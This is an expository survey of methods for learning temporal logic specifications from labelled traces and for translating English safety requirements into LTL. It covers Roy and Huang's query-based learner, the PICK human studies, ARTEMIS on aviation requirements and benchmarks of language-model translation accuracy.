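A rejected trace shows that any formula allowing it is too weak. Successful demonstrations cannot show this, so a learner also needs someone to say yes or no to particular traces. Early methods for learning temporal logic formulas took a fixed set of labelled traces. Later methods choose which traces to ask about, so a person who cannot write a formula only has to answer a few questions about what the robot may do.

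### Turning the search into a puzzle

In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) worked out how to use a SAT solver to search for a formula. A SAT solver is a program that takes a formula of ordinary true-or-false logic, without operators for time, and either finds values for its variables that make it true or proves that none exist. Modern solvers can handle millions of variables.

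The method looks for a temporal formula of size one, then two, then three, until it finds one that fits. For each size, it gives the solver a constraint problem. Some of the unknowns specify which operator or proposition each part of the formula consists of and how the parts connect. The rest record whether each part is true at each step of each trace. The constraints encode what the operators mean and require the whole formula to be true at the first step of every accepted trace and false at the first step of every rejected one.

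Suppose the solver tries GF deliver for the parcel robot. For the trace "pickup; deliver; pickup", which the user rejected, it must fill in these values:

| Part of the formula | Step 1: pickup | Step 2: deliver | Step 3: pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliver | false | true | false |
| F deliver | true | true | false |
| GF deliver | false | false | false |

No delivery happens at or after the last step, so F deliver is false at that step and GF deliver is false at the start, as the user's label requires. If the formula's values also match the labels on the other traces, the puzzle is solved and the learner reads the formula off the solution.

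The method tries formula sizes one at a time in increasing order, so it always returns a smallest formula that fits. Neider and Gavran prefer small formulas because they expect people to understand them more easily. That is plausible, but complexity had no significant effect among the fairly short specifications in the capture-the-flag experiment, and a formula that is easy to read can still be wrong. There may also be several smallest formulas with different meanings. The method returns whichever the solver finds first, though a user can ask for more.

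In tests on 192 sets of random traces, the solver often ran out of time when the traces in a set totaled more than about 2,000 steps (for example, 200 traces of ten steps each). Neider and Gavran therefore added a second algorithm, which learns formulas from tiny subsets of the traces and combines them in a decision tree. With its default settings it never ran out of time, but its formulas were 1.41 times as long on average. They noticed that one of the formulas in a tree was often the target itself, which shows that the right few traces can be as informative as hundreds.

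### Hard searches and wrong labels

The difficulty of the search depends on which operators the formula may contain. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) studies classes of formulas without "not" or "until". If the only operators are "eventually" and "or", a fast algorithm exists. With "eventually" and "and", the problem is NP-complete, meaning a computer can check a proposed formula quickly but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The problem is also NP-complete for "next" with "and", "next" with "or", and "always" with "or". For "next" and "and" alone, a fast algorithm can find a formula at most three times as long as the shortest. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) proves a similar hardness result for full LTL on infinite traces.

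These results concern the worst case, and solvers often do well on ordinary examples. Still, every practical learner has to stop after a certain time or at a certain formula size, and the user's rule may lie beyond that limit.

Wrong labels make the search harder too. If the parcel robot's user rejects "pickup; idle; deliver" by mistake, a learner that must fit every label needs a formula that makes an exception for this trace, and such formulas tend to be longer. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) instead uses a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy some constraints and satisfies the others as far as possible. Neider and Roy explain that the constraints on the formula's syntax are compulsory, while agreement with the labels is optional.

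*Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) describes a test on 148 sets of traces from 12 known formulas, in which the researchers changed 5% of the labels. The MaxSAT learner could stop once it found a formula that disagreed with no more than 10% of the labels. It was much faster than the exact learner and usually returned a formula when the exact learner found none within 15 minutes. But this much tolerance also makes it easier to mistake a rare, informative label for noise.

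### Choosing the questions

Dana Angluin's work on learning automata in the 1980s became the model for learners that ask questions. In a membership query, the learner shows the teacher a trace and asks whether the target accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner shows the teacher a complete hypothesis and asks whether it is correct. If not, the teacher must supply a trace that the hypothesis misclassifies.

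Roy and Huang argue that lay users cannot be expected to answer equivalence queries. The parcel robot's user would have to read G(pickup → F deliver), notice that it allows a double pickup, and write a trace that shows the problem. People who had just been taught the notation for the capture-the-flag experiment were particularly bad at noticing such weaknesses. Two earlier temporal logic learners, one by Camacho and McIlraith and one by Linard and Tůmová, depend on equivalence queries. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar ask users to judge behaviours on which candidate formulas differ, but their learner computes a small set of candidates only once, and that set may not include the right formula.

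Roy and Huang's learner needs only membership queries, with optional hints in plain language. It works like this:

1. The user labels a few initial traces.
2. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis.
3. It compares the hypothesis with a rival from the list and looks for a distinguishing trace. If none exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, and the learner drops the rival without asking the user anything.
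4. If there is a distinguishing trace, the user labels it. The learner discards every formula that disagrees with the label. If this includes the hypothesis, the rival replaces it.
5. The learner repeats steps 3 and 4 until it cannot distinguish any remaining formula from the hypothesis.

Every answer eliminates the hypothesis or the rival, and usually many other formulas as well. To find a distinguishing trace, the learner first tries all short traces, up to 5,000 of them. If they all fail, it searches through longer traces one step at a time and keeps track of what each formula still requires. Here is how that works for the one-at-a-time rule and a weaker formula that only requires a delivery at some step after each pickup:

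| Step | Still required by G(pickup → FX deliver) | Still required by G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)) |
|---|---|---|
| pickup | a delivery | a delivery, with no pickup before it |
| pickup | a delivery | cannot be satisfied any more |
| deliver | nothing | cannot be satisfied any more |

After the third step, the weaker formula accepts and the one-at-a-time formula rejects, so the search stops. The search tries shorter traces before longer ones, so the user always gets a shortest trace that distinguishes the two formulas.

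### The pickup-and-delivery run

Roy and Huang illustrate the method with a simulated user and the one-at-a-time rule as the target. The user starts by accepting the trace "pickup; deliver" and rejecting a trace with a single step at which pickup and deliver both hold. The rejection already rules out the response formula.

The learner then prompts the user for anything the robot should have done but didn't, and the user replies that a delivery has to follow each pickup. In logic, this hint is the response formula G(pickup → F deliver). The formula would be too weak as a specification, but it is correct as a hint because every trace that the target accepts also satisfies it. The learner therefore starts with formulas at least as strict as the hint.

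Later in the run, the hypothesis is G(pickup → FX deliver) and the rival is the target. The learner presents the trace "pickup; pickup; deliver", the user rejects it, and the target becomes the new hypothesis. The run ends when no remaining formula differs from this hypothesis. By then the user has labelled 16 traces, including the two initial ones. Without the hint, the same run requires 20 labelled traces.

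A human user might have trouble judging the initial trace, which has only one step, because they must decide whether a robot can pick up a parcel and deliver it at the same moment. Someone who had never thought about this might accept the trace because the parcel arrives. That answer would eliminate the target, and no later answer could restore it.

Roy and Huang's method can avoid strange questions of this type if it has a model of the environment, which lists the robot's possible states and the actions that lead from one to another. The learner then asks only about traces that the model allows. However, someone has to build the model, and the learner will never ask about an event that the model wrongly excludes.

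### What the theorem guarantees

Roy and Huang prove that if the searched class contains the target formula, the learner asks at most N − 1 questions after the initial labels and returns a formula equivalent to the target. Two formulas are equivalent if they accept the same traces, and N is the number of formulas in the class that are not equivalent to each other.

The proof is short. The labels come from the target formula, so no label can eliminate it. Every question eliminates at least one formula and everything equivalent to it. When no questions are left, the remaining formulas all have the same meaning, and the target is one of them.

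The proof requires error-free labels, a search that never misses a distinguishing trace, and a learner that compares the hypothesis with every rival, not just a few promising ones. The hardest condition to check in practice is that the class contains the target.

Suppose the parcel robot's learner has only two candidate formulas left, the response formula and GF deliver. It queries the user about the trace "pickup; deliver; idle". The user accepts this trace, which eliminates GF deliver, and the learner returns the response formula. It never queries the user about "pickup; pickup; deliver", because that trace satisfies both candidates. The learner only uses traces on which candidates disagree, so its queries will not reveal an error that all the candidates share.

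A bigger class makes this less likely, but no class is big enough for every purpose. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, as the first section explained, shows that finite sets of labelled traces cannot single out most LTL formulas unless something restricts the alternatives. Computing time and memory also limit the size of the class. With formulas up to size eight, Roy and Huang's program generated as many as 5.1 million candidates and took about eight seconds per run. In a single test at size nine, it generated 31.4 million, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

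They also tried a SAT solver in place of the list. It needed only 0.6 gigabytes for size nine, but only two of eight runs finished within ten minutes, and none of eight did for size ten. In all 16 runs the hypothesis was already correct. The solver spent the remaining time ruling out other encodings of the same formulas, because it has to exclude each one separately before the learner can confirm that no different formula remains.

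### Results with a simulated teacher

The main experiment had 36 target formulas of sizes two to seven, based on common specification patterns. For 20 of them, the learner could ask about any sequence of three events. The other 16 were tasks in four small simulated environments, such as fetching coffee in an office, driving a taxi passenger to a destination or using a key to open a door. A program that knew the target labelled every trace correctly. Each run started with ten random traces, and the researchers repeated it with five different sets of random choices.

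When the learner compared all rivals, it succeeded in all 100 runs with unrestricted traces and all 80 in the environments. Counting the initial labels, it needed an average of 16.2 labels for unrestricted traces and 12.5 in the environments. For targets of size seven, the average was 20.9, which is far below the theorem's upper limit. If every label halved a list of 5.1 million formulas, it would take about 22 labels to get down to one, and many formulas on the list are equivalent anyway.

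The experiment confirms that the software behaves in line with the theorem, and that the number of questions stays small enough for a person to answer. But the researchers ensured that the theorem's conditions held by setting the maximum size to one more than the target's size, so the class always contained the target and nothing much larger. A real user doesn't know how many symbols their rule would need in LTL. Roy and Huang list removing this assumption as future work.

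Comparing the hypothesis with all rivals also mattered. In a quicker version, the learner compared it with only three rivals per round and stopped if none of them led to a question. This version found the target in 64 to 100 of the 100 runs with unrestricted traces, depending on how it chose the three, and in only 40 to 64 of the 80 runs in the environments. Choosing the rivals most similar to the hypothesis was the worst method for unrestricted traces, since many of them were the same formula in different notation. The quicker version saved few labels, at most 3.8 on average.

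Success is also a weaker result when traces must come from an environment, because different formulas can agree on every run the environment allows. In the taxi simulation, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the taxi picks up the passenger and later delivers them" are true of exactly the same runs, because a taxi cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up. The learner may return either formula, and the researchers count both as correct.

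That is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. But suppose the parcel robot has only one gripper, so it cannot pick up a second parcel before delivering the first. The response formula and the one-at-a-time formula then agree on every trace this robot can produce, and the learner would prefer the response formula because it is shorter. If the office later buys a robot with two grippers and reuses the specification, it will allow double pickups, even though every answer the learner received was correct.

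### Hints that shrink the search

Hints are useful because a yes-or-no answer does not include the reason for it. In the experiment, the simulated user could give a hint by naming a type of problem, such as a missing event or a wrong order, or by stating a partial requirement. Using a correct hint about the type of problem to decide which formulas to search first reduced the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 for unrestricted traces and from 12.5 to 10.5 in the environments.

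The learner could use the same hint to rank the rivals without excluding any. A wrong hint then did no harm, and every run that compared all rivals still found the target. But when wrong hints narrowed the search, success fell to 74% for unrestricted traces and 54% in the environments. With wrong partial requirements, tested only on unrestricted traces, success fell to 58%.

For example, suppose the parcel robot's user says that a parcel should be delivered "straight after" its pickup, and someone translates this as G(pickup → X deliver), which requires delivery at the very next step. The user only meant that the robot should not go on another errand first. The learner starts with formulas that reject every short trace the translated hint rejects, including "pickup; idle; deliver". It asks only about traces on which these formulas disagree, so it never asks about this one. It widens the search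 only if the labels eliminate every formula in this narrow class. Unless one of the initial traces includes a delay before a delivery, the learner will return the translated hint, which is too strict.

Some of the failures were less serious. In one, the target was GF a and the learner returned FG a. On finite traces, both formulas mean that a holds at the last step, and they differ only on a trace with no steps. However, the researchers chose wrong requirements that were as close to correct as possible, and these still made the learner fail in 42 of 100 runs. The experiment also assumed that a user's hint would be translated into logic correctly, and did not test this. Correct translation is the hard part when researchers use distinguishing traces to check formulas translated from written requirements.

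### Checking the result with random traces

Distinguishing traces cannot expose an error that all the candidates share, so a different check is needed for the finished formula. Roy and Huang's learner can draw P random traces, ask the user to label them, and compare the labels with the formula's answers. If they all agree, then with confidence 1 − δ the formula's error rate is at most

ln(1/δ) / P

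The error rate is the probability that the formula gives the wrong answer on a trace drawn from the same source. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the error rate is at most 5% after 60 tests without a disagreement, and at most 1% after 300.

To derive the bound, suppose the formula is wrong on more than a fraction ε of the traces. Each test then misses the error with probability less than 1 − ε, and all P tests miss it with probability less than (1 − ε)^P, which is at most e^(−εP). Setting e^(−εP) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. It holds regardless of how the learner found the formula or whether the class contained the target.

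Roy and Huang tried the check on the formulas from the quicker version of the learner, of which 179 were wrong.

| Where the wrong formulas came from | Wrong formulas | Caught within 60 tests | Caught within 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted traces | 44 | 44 | not needed |
| Key-and-door environments | 15 | – | 15 |
| Office | 105 | – | 6 |
| Taxi | 15 | – | 0 |
| All environments | 135 | 3 | 21 |

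The wrong formulas that went undetected did not violate the bound, because their estimated error rate was at most 0.2% and passing 60 tests only bounds the error rate at 5%. A formula with an error rate of 0.2% has an 89% chance of passing 60 tests and a 55% chance of passing 300. Detecting it with 95% probability would take about 1,500 tests, which is more traces than any user will label.

Yet a formula with an error rate of 0.2% can be badly wrong. The random traces in the office came from a simulated robot that chose every move at random and usually stopped after about ten steps. Suppose the task is to fetch coffee and take it to the office. This robot almost never manages that, so the correct answer for nearly every test trace is "reject", and a formula that rejects everything would be right almost every time. Roy and Huang mention such a formula, which requires the robot to start in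 a place where it never starts. No possible run satisfies it, so it would be useless as a specification.

The same applies to dangerous behaviour that random movement seldom produces. When the parcel robot moves at random, it may rarely pick up two parcels in a row, so the response formula will pass the check. But if collecting two parcels per trip saves time and the specification allows it, an efficient planner will do so on every trip. An error that affected one random trace in 500 will then affect every planned trace.

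Better test traces could come from running a planner under the learned formula and asking the user to label what it does, much as Chou and colleagues noticed the tilted coffee cup in their planner's output. This would reveal double pickups on the first trip, but not that a formula is too strict, because the planner never produces behaviour that the formula forbids.

### People as teachers

Everything so far assumes that the teacher is always right, but a group at Brown University has tested people instead of assuming this. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents PICK, a tool for checking the output of language models. The user describes a rule in English, a language model proposes several formal versions, and the user judges examples on which these versions differ.

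The group compared this with reading the formal versions. One study used regular expressions, which are patterns for text such as dates, and another used access-control policies, which determine who may do what with which files. Some participants chose from about four listed candidates. Others judged examples while PICK kept score, with the list either visible or hidden. Each condition had 50 crowdworkers, and the table gives the percentage with the right outcome.

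| Rule | Chose from the list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

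People who judged examples did better on all seven rules, and on five of the rules at least one of the differences was statistically significant. Showing the list alongside the examples made no significant difference. Experience with the notation did not make up for the lack of examples. Of the 50 people who chose regular expressions from the list, 13 said they used them regularly, and none of the 13 got both the a-and-b words and the dates right.

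The dates are relevant to the theorem's condition because the list contained no correct answer. Participants who judged examples were counted as correct if they eliminated every candidate, and about two thirds did. With a small class, it is therefore possible to discover that the target is missing, but a class of millions will almost always contain some formula that fits. The result for the dates probably overstates how well the method works, because careless labelling can also eliminate every candidate and would have been counted as correct. In the access-control study, where a correct answer was always available, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely to eliminate everything as those who chose from the list.

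The LTL study comes closest to Roy and Huang's setting. Its 50 participants had some programming experience and knew basic true-or-false logic. In *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk about the research, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues describe them as having "essentially no knowledge of LTL". Participants read three rules about coloured lights and judged whether pictures of traces followed them, without ever seeing a formula. The candidate formulas came from the earlier misconception studies, in which people trained in LTL had written them for the same rules. One candidate for each rule was correct.

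The novices ended with the correct formula in 84 of 150 cases, or 56%. In the two earlier studies, people who knew LTL wrote a correct formula 43% and 44% of the time. The novices did much better than those people on the rule that the red light is on in exactly one state. A common wrong answer for this rule, F(red ∧ X G ¬red), allows the light to come on twice, which is hard to see in the formula but obvious in a picture of the trace. On the other two rules, the differences were not statistically significant.

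This supports the idea that people without training can do as well as trained people if they only have to judge traces. The comparison is unfair, however, because the trained participants had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices were unknowingly choosing among three to nine candidates that always included the correct one. That makes the remaining errors more worrying. The human teachers failed in 44% of cases with nine candidates or fewer, whereas Roy and Huang's simulated teacher led the learner to the target every time, out of millions of formulas.

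### What a wrong answer costs

Roy and Huang's learner discards a formula as soon as one label contradicts it, so a single mistake by the user eliminates the target. If the learner needs 16 labels, a user who gets 3% of labels wrong has about a 61% chance of getting them all right, and a user who gets 20% wrong has about a 3% chance. These error rates are realistic, since in the tests of LTL knowledge described earlier, students on a course about autonomous agents misjudged 2% or 3% of traces, and embedded-systems students misjudged 20% even after a lecture. The students were comparing traces with formulas, though, and people may be better at comparing traces with what they want.

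Wrong labels also make the final check less reliable, because it fails at the first disagreement between the formula and a label. With 3% of labels wrong, even a perfect formula would pass 60 tests only about 16% of the time. A user who saw a failure couldn't tell whether the formula or the label was wrong.

Prasad and colleagues ran into this problem in their pilot studies on regular expressions. They first eliminated a candidate after one contradiction, and many participants ended up with none. When they required two contradictions, the share of such participants fell by 27% on average. They kept the new rule for the main studies, where they also required four accepted examples in favour of a candidate before it could be selected.

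Tolerating wrong answers requires extra questions. Participants who reached the right answer needed a median of 14 judgements for the rule with nine candidates and 16 for the rule with seven. Roy and Huang's learner needed about as many to find one formula among thousands or millions. When two candidates differ on only one example, a second contradiction is impossible, so PICK accepts one, and the user's answer on that example has to be right.

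A version of Roy and Huang's learner that tolerated a wrong answer would face this difficulty on a larger scale. It would have to keep every formula that contradicts only one answer, so each answer would eliminate fewer formulas. Repeating a question could catch occasional slips, but not a consistent misunderstanding, such as that of a user who thinks "idle" means the robot has broken down and rejects every trace that contains it.

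The examples also have to be easy to judge, as short traces of coloured lights and parcel deliveries are. Prasad and colleagues left out database queries partly because the results can be long tables that nobody can check at a glance. They cite APEL, a similar tool for databases, whose users struggled with some outputs even though the databases were small. Robot traces can also get long. In Roy and Huang's environments, only traces of 14 to 26 steps contradicted some of the wrong hints.

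PICK also lets people answer "unsure", which eliminates no candidates, and some participants used this option. Roy and Huang's membership queries allow only yes or no. A user who has never considered whether the robot may pick up and deliver in the same step can do little better than guess, but the learner will treat the answer as a firm requirement and discard every formula that conflicts with it.

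## Safety requirements translated from English into temporal logic

Roy and Huang's learner starts with thousands or millions of formulas because it has almost no information about the user's rule. Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices usually have more information to start from, because they write their requirements in English first. A language model can turn each sentence into a list of candidate formulas, and a person can then choose among them by judging traces.

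Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, present ARTEMIS, a tool that works this way. Their running example is a requirement from one of ten challenge problems that the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin published to test verification tools. The problem concerns an autopilot that has to keep an aircraft safe near obstacles. When the pilot is not in control and the system is supported and free of failures, exceeding the sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup", which makes the aircraft climb.

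### Several meanings in one sentence

The sentence sounds clear but omits details that a programmer needs. It does not specify whether the pullup should start in the same step as the sensor reading passes its limit or one step later, whether a reading that stays beyond the limit for a minute counts as one event or many, or how long the pullup should last. Mavridou, in *Formalizing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, considers three interpretations and reports that Lockheed Martin's model of the autopilot satisfied none of them. Either the model was faulty or its builders interpreted the sentence in a fourth way.

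NASA developed FRETish to avoid such doubts. It is a restricted form of English in which every permitted sentence has one logical meaning, and a tool called FRET translates it into temporal logic. Mendoza and colleagues give this as one plausible version of the autopilot requirement, leaving out the name of the component and the word "shall":

while !standby & support & !fail, upon limit, at next point pullup

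| Field | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | while !standby & support & !fail | The rule applies only during these periods ("!" means "not"). |
| Condition | upon limit | A reading beyond its limit triggers the rule. |
| Timing | at next point | The response is due one step after the trigger. |
| Response | pullup | The autopilot must do this. |

A condition can begin with "upon" or "whenever". "Upon limit" refers only to a step at which the reading passes its limit, and "whenever limit" refers to every step at which the reading is beyond it. The difference shows up in this trace, in which the scope applies throughout:

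| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading beyond its limit | no | yes | yes | no |
| Pullup | no | no | yes | no |

With "upon limit", the only trigger is at step 2, so the rule requires a pullup at step 3 and accepts the trace. With "whenever limit", step 3 is also a trigger, so the rule requires another pullup at step 4 and rejects the trace.

Mavridou is one of ARTEMIS's developers, but her slides formalise the same sentence differently, as

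G((limits ∧ autopilot) → pullup)

where "autopilot" stands for the three conditions in the scope. This formula rejects the trace because there is no pullup at step 2. Neither version makes the pullup latch in the usual engineering sense, which is to stay on after the trigger has passed. FRETish can express that as well, with the timing "always".

People can still write the wrong requirement in a notation with exact meanings. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), who built the tools, describe taking three attempts to formalise another autopilot rule. It covers what happens if an aircraft is banking by more than 30 degrees when a certain mode engages. Their first FRETish version applied only at the step where the condition became true, but they had meant every step where it was true. They noticed the mistake in FRET's simulator, which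 lets users set the values in a trace and check whether it satisfies the rule. After correcting it, they realised that they had hidden part of the timing inside a proposition, "roll hold mode engagement", and rewrote the rule again so that it applied on entry to the mode.

### How ARTEMIS narrows the choice

ARTEMIS uses a language model for the first step and exact logical tools for the rest:

1. The language model splits the sentence into phrases and proposes several FRETish versions of each. It translates "exceeding sensor limits" as "upon limit" and "whenever limit", and offers nine versions of the phrase about the pullup, including "immediately", "at next point" and "eventually".
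2. A person checks the split. In one rejected attempt, the condition that the pilot is not in control had disappeared. In another, a phrase did not correspond to any FRETish field.
3. For each version of a phrase, the tool derives a small formula that leaves out the propositions belonging to the rest of the sentence. For "at next point pullup" this is simply X pullup.
4. The tool looks for a trace that about half of the remaining versions accept. The person accepts or rejects the trace, and the tool discards the versions that disagree. When it can no longer distinguish between the versions of one phrase, it moves on to the next.

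For the pullup phrase, the person might first see "no pullup; pullup". Accepting it rules out the reading "immediately". The next trace might be "no pullup; no pullup; pullup", and rejecting it rules out "eventually". These traces are much easier to read than ones with all five propositions, but the person has to remember that the first step is the moment of the trigger, which the trace does not show.

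Splitting the sentence also gives the person fewer options to compare. One version of the scope, two of the condition and nine of the pullup phrase would make 18 complete formulas, but the person only has to choose between two versions of the condition and then among nine of the pullup phrase.

An earlier tool, LTLTalk, also combined English with distinguishing traces. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar designed it for robot tasks, which users describe with one sentence and one example trace (*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*). LTLTalk shows the user a trace on which the two most likely candidates differ. An answer may eliminate only one candidate, so nine candidates could require eight answers. In Mendoza and colleagues' example, halving the candidates with each answer reduces nine to one in three answers. Some of the nine must take a fourth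 answer, since three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible outcomes. Halving also depends on the candidates, because if no trace satisfies more than one of them, each rejection eliminates just one.

### Earlier translators

Other tools had already divided the translation into smaller steps. nl2spec, from 2023, uses a language model to translate fragments of the sentence as well as the whole, and shows the user the formula for each fragment. This helps a user who can read temporal logic, but the earlier experiments showed that even trained readers often misjudge formulas.

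NL2TL and Lang2LTL use a method called lifting, which replaces phrases about the subject matter with placeholders before translation. In *Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs*, Meng, Lorch and colleagues give the example "If you are born, then eventually you will die", which lifting turns into "If P1, then eventually P2". The language model translates this into P1 → F P2, and a last step, called grounding, replaces P1 and P2 with propositions about the real system. The method works well when each phrase corresponds to one proposition, but in the requirements that Mendoza and colleagues collected, a phrase often corresponds to a combination of propositions, such as "not standby and supported and not failing".

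Meng and colleagues at GE Aerospace tested a lifting method on 19 requirements for an aircraft's landing gear. They removed ambiguities from the requirements by hand, then translated them with Mistral 7B, a small model. They scored nine translations as perfect, eight as nearly correct and two as wrong. All ten faulty translations involved durations. For a door that stays closed for more than seven seconds, the model had to write one condition per second, but it skipped the seventh second and went from the sixth to the eighth.

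One of the "perfect" translations is also wrong. The requirement says that in normal mode, the valves that extend or retract the gear may operate only when three doors are open. For extension, with the three doors combined into one proposition, the formula is

G(¬extend U (normal ∧ doors_open))

This forbids extending the gear whenever the system is not in normal mode, although the English rule covers only normal mode. And because "until" requires its second part to happen, the doors must open again and again for as long as the system runs. An aircraft that stayed parked with its doors closed would eventually violate the rule. A correct formula is shorter:

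G((normal ∧ extend) → doors_open)

Meng and colleagues wrote the reference formula themselves, and it contains the same two errors, so the comparison could not reveal them. Published test sets may have similar problems. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) quotes an example in which a robot should go to the green room and then the blue room. As printed, the reference formula is F green → F blue, which a robot can satisfy by staying in a third room.

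### How well ARTEMIS did

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 real requirements in five sets. Domain experts had already formalised them, and for three of the sets the researchers asked three experts to add every other reasonable interpretation they could think of. The experts found as many as 64 for one ventilator requirement. The tests used two language models from 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and Google's gemini-2.5-flash. Each method produced ten candidate formulas per requirement and succeeded if at least one was equivalent to one of the experts' formulas. The last two columns compare ARTEMIS's success rate with that of the best competing method.

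| Set | Requirements | Plausible formulas per requirement | With Gemini | With GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical ventilator | 121 | 1–64 | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Robots working with people at nuclear sites | 46 | 1–10 | 1.57 times | 1.73 times |
| Lockheed Martin aviation problems | 15 | 1–20 | 1.25 times | 1.08 times |
| Mixed requirements from the DeepSTL project | 14 | 1 | 1.08 times | equal |
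| Thales indoor positioning system | 22 | 1 | 1.33 times | 2.83 times |
| All five | 218 | 1–64 | 1.57 times | 1.43 times |

The competing methods included adapted versions of nl2spec and NL2TL. Another gave the language model the same patterns as ARTEMIS, but written as temporal logic formulas instead of restricted English. ARTEMIS did better overall, which suggests that these models work more reliably in English than in logic.

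Ratios can make modest results look good, though. Mendoza and colleagues found 101 requirements that SynthTL, a tool that splits sentences according to the structure of logic, could not solve. In ten attempts at each, ARTEMIS produced an acceptable formula for 61% of them with Gemini but only 27% with GPT.

The researchers then let Gemini continue until it produced an acceptable formula or reached 1,000 candidates. It failed to produce an acceptable formula for 31 of the 218 requirements (14.22%). Among the requirements where it succeeded, the most candidates it needed was 994. That is too many formulas for a person to read through, so the method for choosing among them is important.

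The researchers gave ARTEMIS and LTLTalk the same candidates and measured the effort of choosing among them. The most demanding requirement took 93 traces with LTLTalk and 11 with ARTEMIS. On average, LTLTalk needed 1.74 times as many traces as ARTEMIS, and 2.52 times as many for requirements with more than ten candidates. ARTEMIS's traces also had fewer propositions, 3.33 on average, but were slightly longer. Generating the traces took 19 seconds on average and about 40 minutes in the slowest case.

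### What the measures leave out

A result counts as a success in the accuracy test if any of the model's ten formulas matches one interpretation on the experts' list, even if the engineer who wrote the requirement meant a different one. A person who used only the model's first answer would get an acceptable formula less often.

In the effort test, the researchers simulated the user by accepting and rejecting traces according to an expert's formula, so every answer was correct and consistent. ARTEMIS discards a candidate after a single contrary answer, as Roy and Huang's learner does. A real user who misjudges 3% of traces would get all 11 right only about 72% of the time. Mendoza and colleagues also treat checking the split sentence as negligible work because it only requires reading English. It may take little time, but they did not measure how often people overlook a missing phrase.

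For the effort test, the researchers also added the experts' formulas to the candidates so that each requirement had at least one acceptable formula. This makes sense for counting traces, but it means the test doesn't show what would happen with the 31 requirements for which the language model never found one. A user would answer a few questions, every answer would eliminate some candidates, and the last one left would be wrong. The user would notice only if their answers eliminated every version of some phrase.

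Finally, the language model did not have to choose the atomic propositions, because the prompt listed them. For most sets the list covered a whole component of the system, but for the nuclear robots it covered only the requirement being translated. Mendoza and colleagues supplied the propositions so that a program could compare the formulas, and others do the same. In practice, someone must choose the propositions and connect them to the actual system. Mavridou points out that a proposition such as "limits" has no meaning in Lockheed Martin's model until an engineer maps it to a signal. If the engineer picks the wrong signal, verification will check a different rule from the one the user approved. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* notes that two common test sets omit this mapping.

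### Ambiguity and mistranslation

A formula can differ from the user's intent because the requirement is ambiguous or because the formula is erroneous. Mendoza and colleagues call a requirement ambiguous if experts would defend formulas with different meanings for it, and a formula erroneous if no expert would defend it. The choice between "upon limit" and "whenever limit" is an ambiguity. The formula that skips the seventh second is erroneous, since nobody who reads "more than seven seconds" would leave that second out.

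A better language model can avoid mistranslations such as miscounted seconds or misplaced operators, but more accurate translation cannot resolve ambiguity, because the sentence does not contain the missing information. If the engineer had one of the ventilator requirement's 64 interpretations in mind, a translator that made no errors but picked among the 64 at random would match that intent once in 64 attempts on average.

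A better model could still help with ambiguity by finding the answer in a design document, noticing that a sentence has several meanings, or listing them all for the engineer. The evaluation in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) requires the output to include all admissible interpretations. If the documents do not settle which meaning is intended, a person has to decide. For the autopilot, that person should understand flight safety, because the decision affects when the aircraft climbs.

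Some requirements written in English have no defensible meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) cites an example from a set of difficult requirements that came with nl2spec: "a must always hold, but if is exceeds, it allow two timestamps to recover". The researchers could not work out what it meant, even with the reference formula.

The distinction also affects how to read accuracy figures. Most tests compare each translation with a single reference formula, so they count defensible alternatives as errors and understate the accuracy of language models. A test that accepts any formula on a long list can overstate how often a translation matches the particular meaning a user has in mind.

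### Correct form and correct meaning

Software can instantly check that a formula is well formed, with matching brackets and the right number of operands for each operator. Checking that its meaning matches the English requirement is much harder without a reference translation, and tests that have one show that many well-formed translations are wrong.

*Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were given the atomic propositions and translated 447 sentences into temporal logic, 306 from the materials of Greenman and colleagues and 141 from textbooks and similar sources. A model checker compared each formula with a reference formula, and on average 24.37% were equivalent.

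Contrary to the paper's title, the models also struggled with syntax, and only about half of their outputs were valid LTL. Results improved when the models built the formula as a Python data structure, with a separate constructor for each operator. The best models then got just over 61% right, which is between the students' and researchers' scores in the original experiments, though the questions were not identical.

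Most of the errors in meaning involved temporal operators with the wrong scope or nesting. Some models also confused "always" with "eventually". More formulas were only too weak than only too strict, although Danso and colleagues say that their results suggest a tendency to over-specify. The formula accepted everything the reference accepted in 34.45% of cases and rejected everything the reference rejected in 31.51%. Both figures include the 24.37% that were equivalent, so about 10% were only too weak and 7% were only too strict. Weak formulas were also the ones that people overlooked most often in the capture-the-flag experiment.

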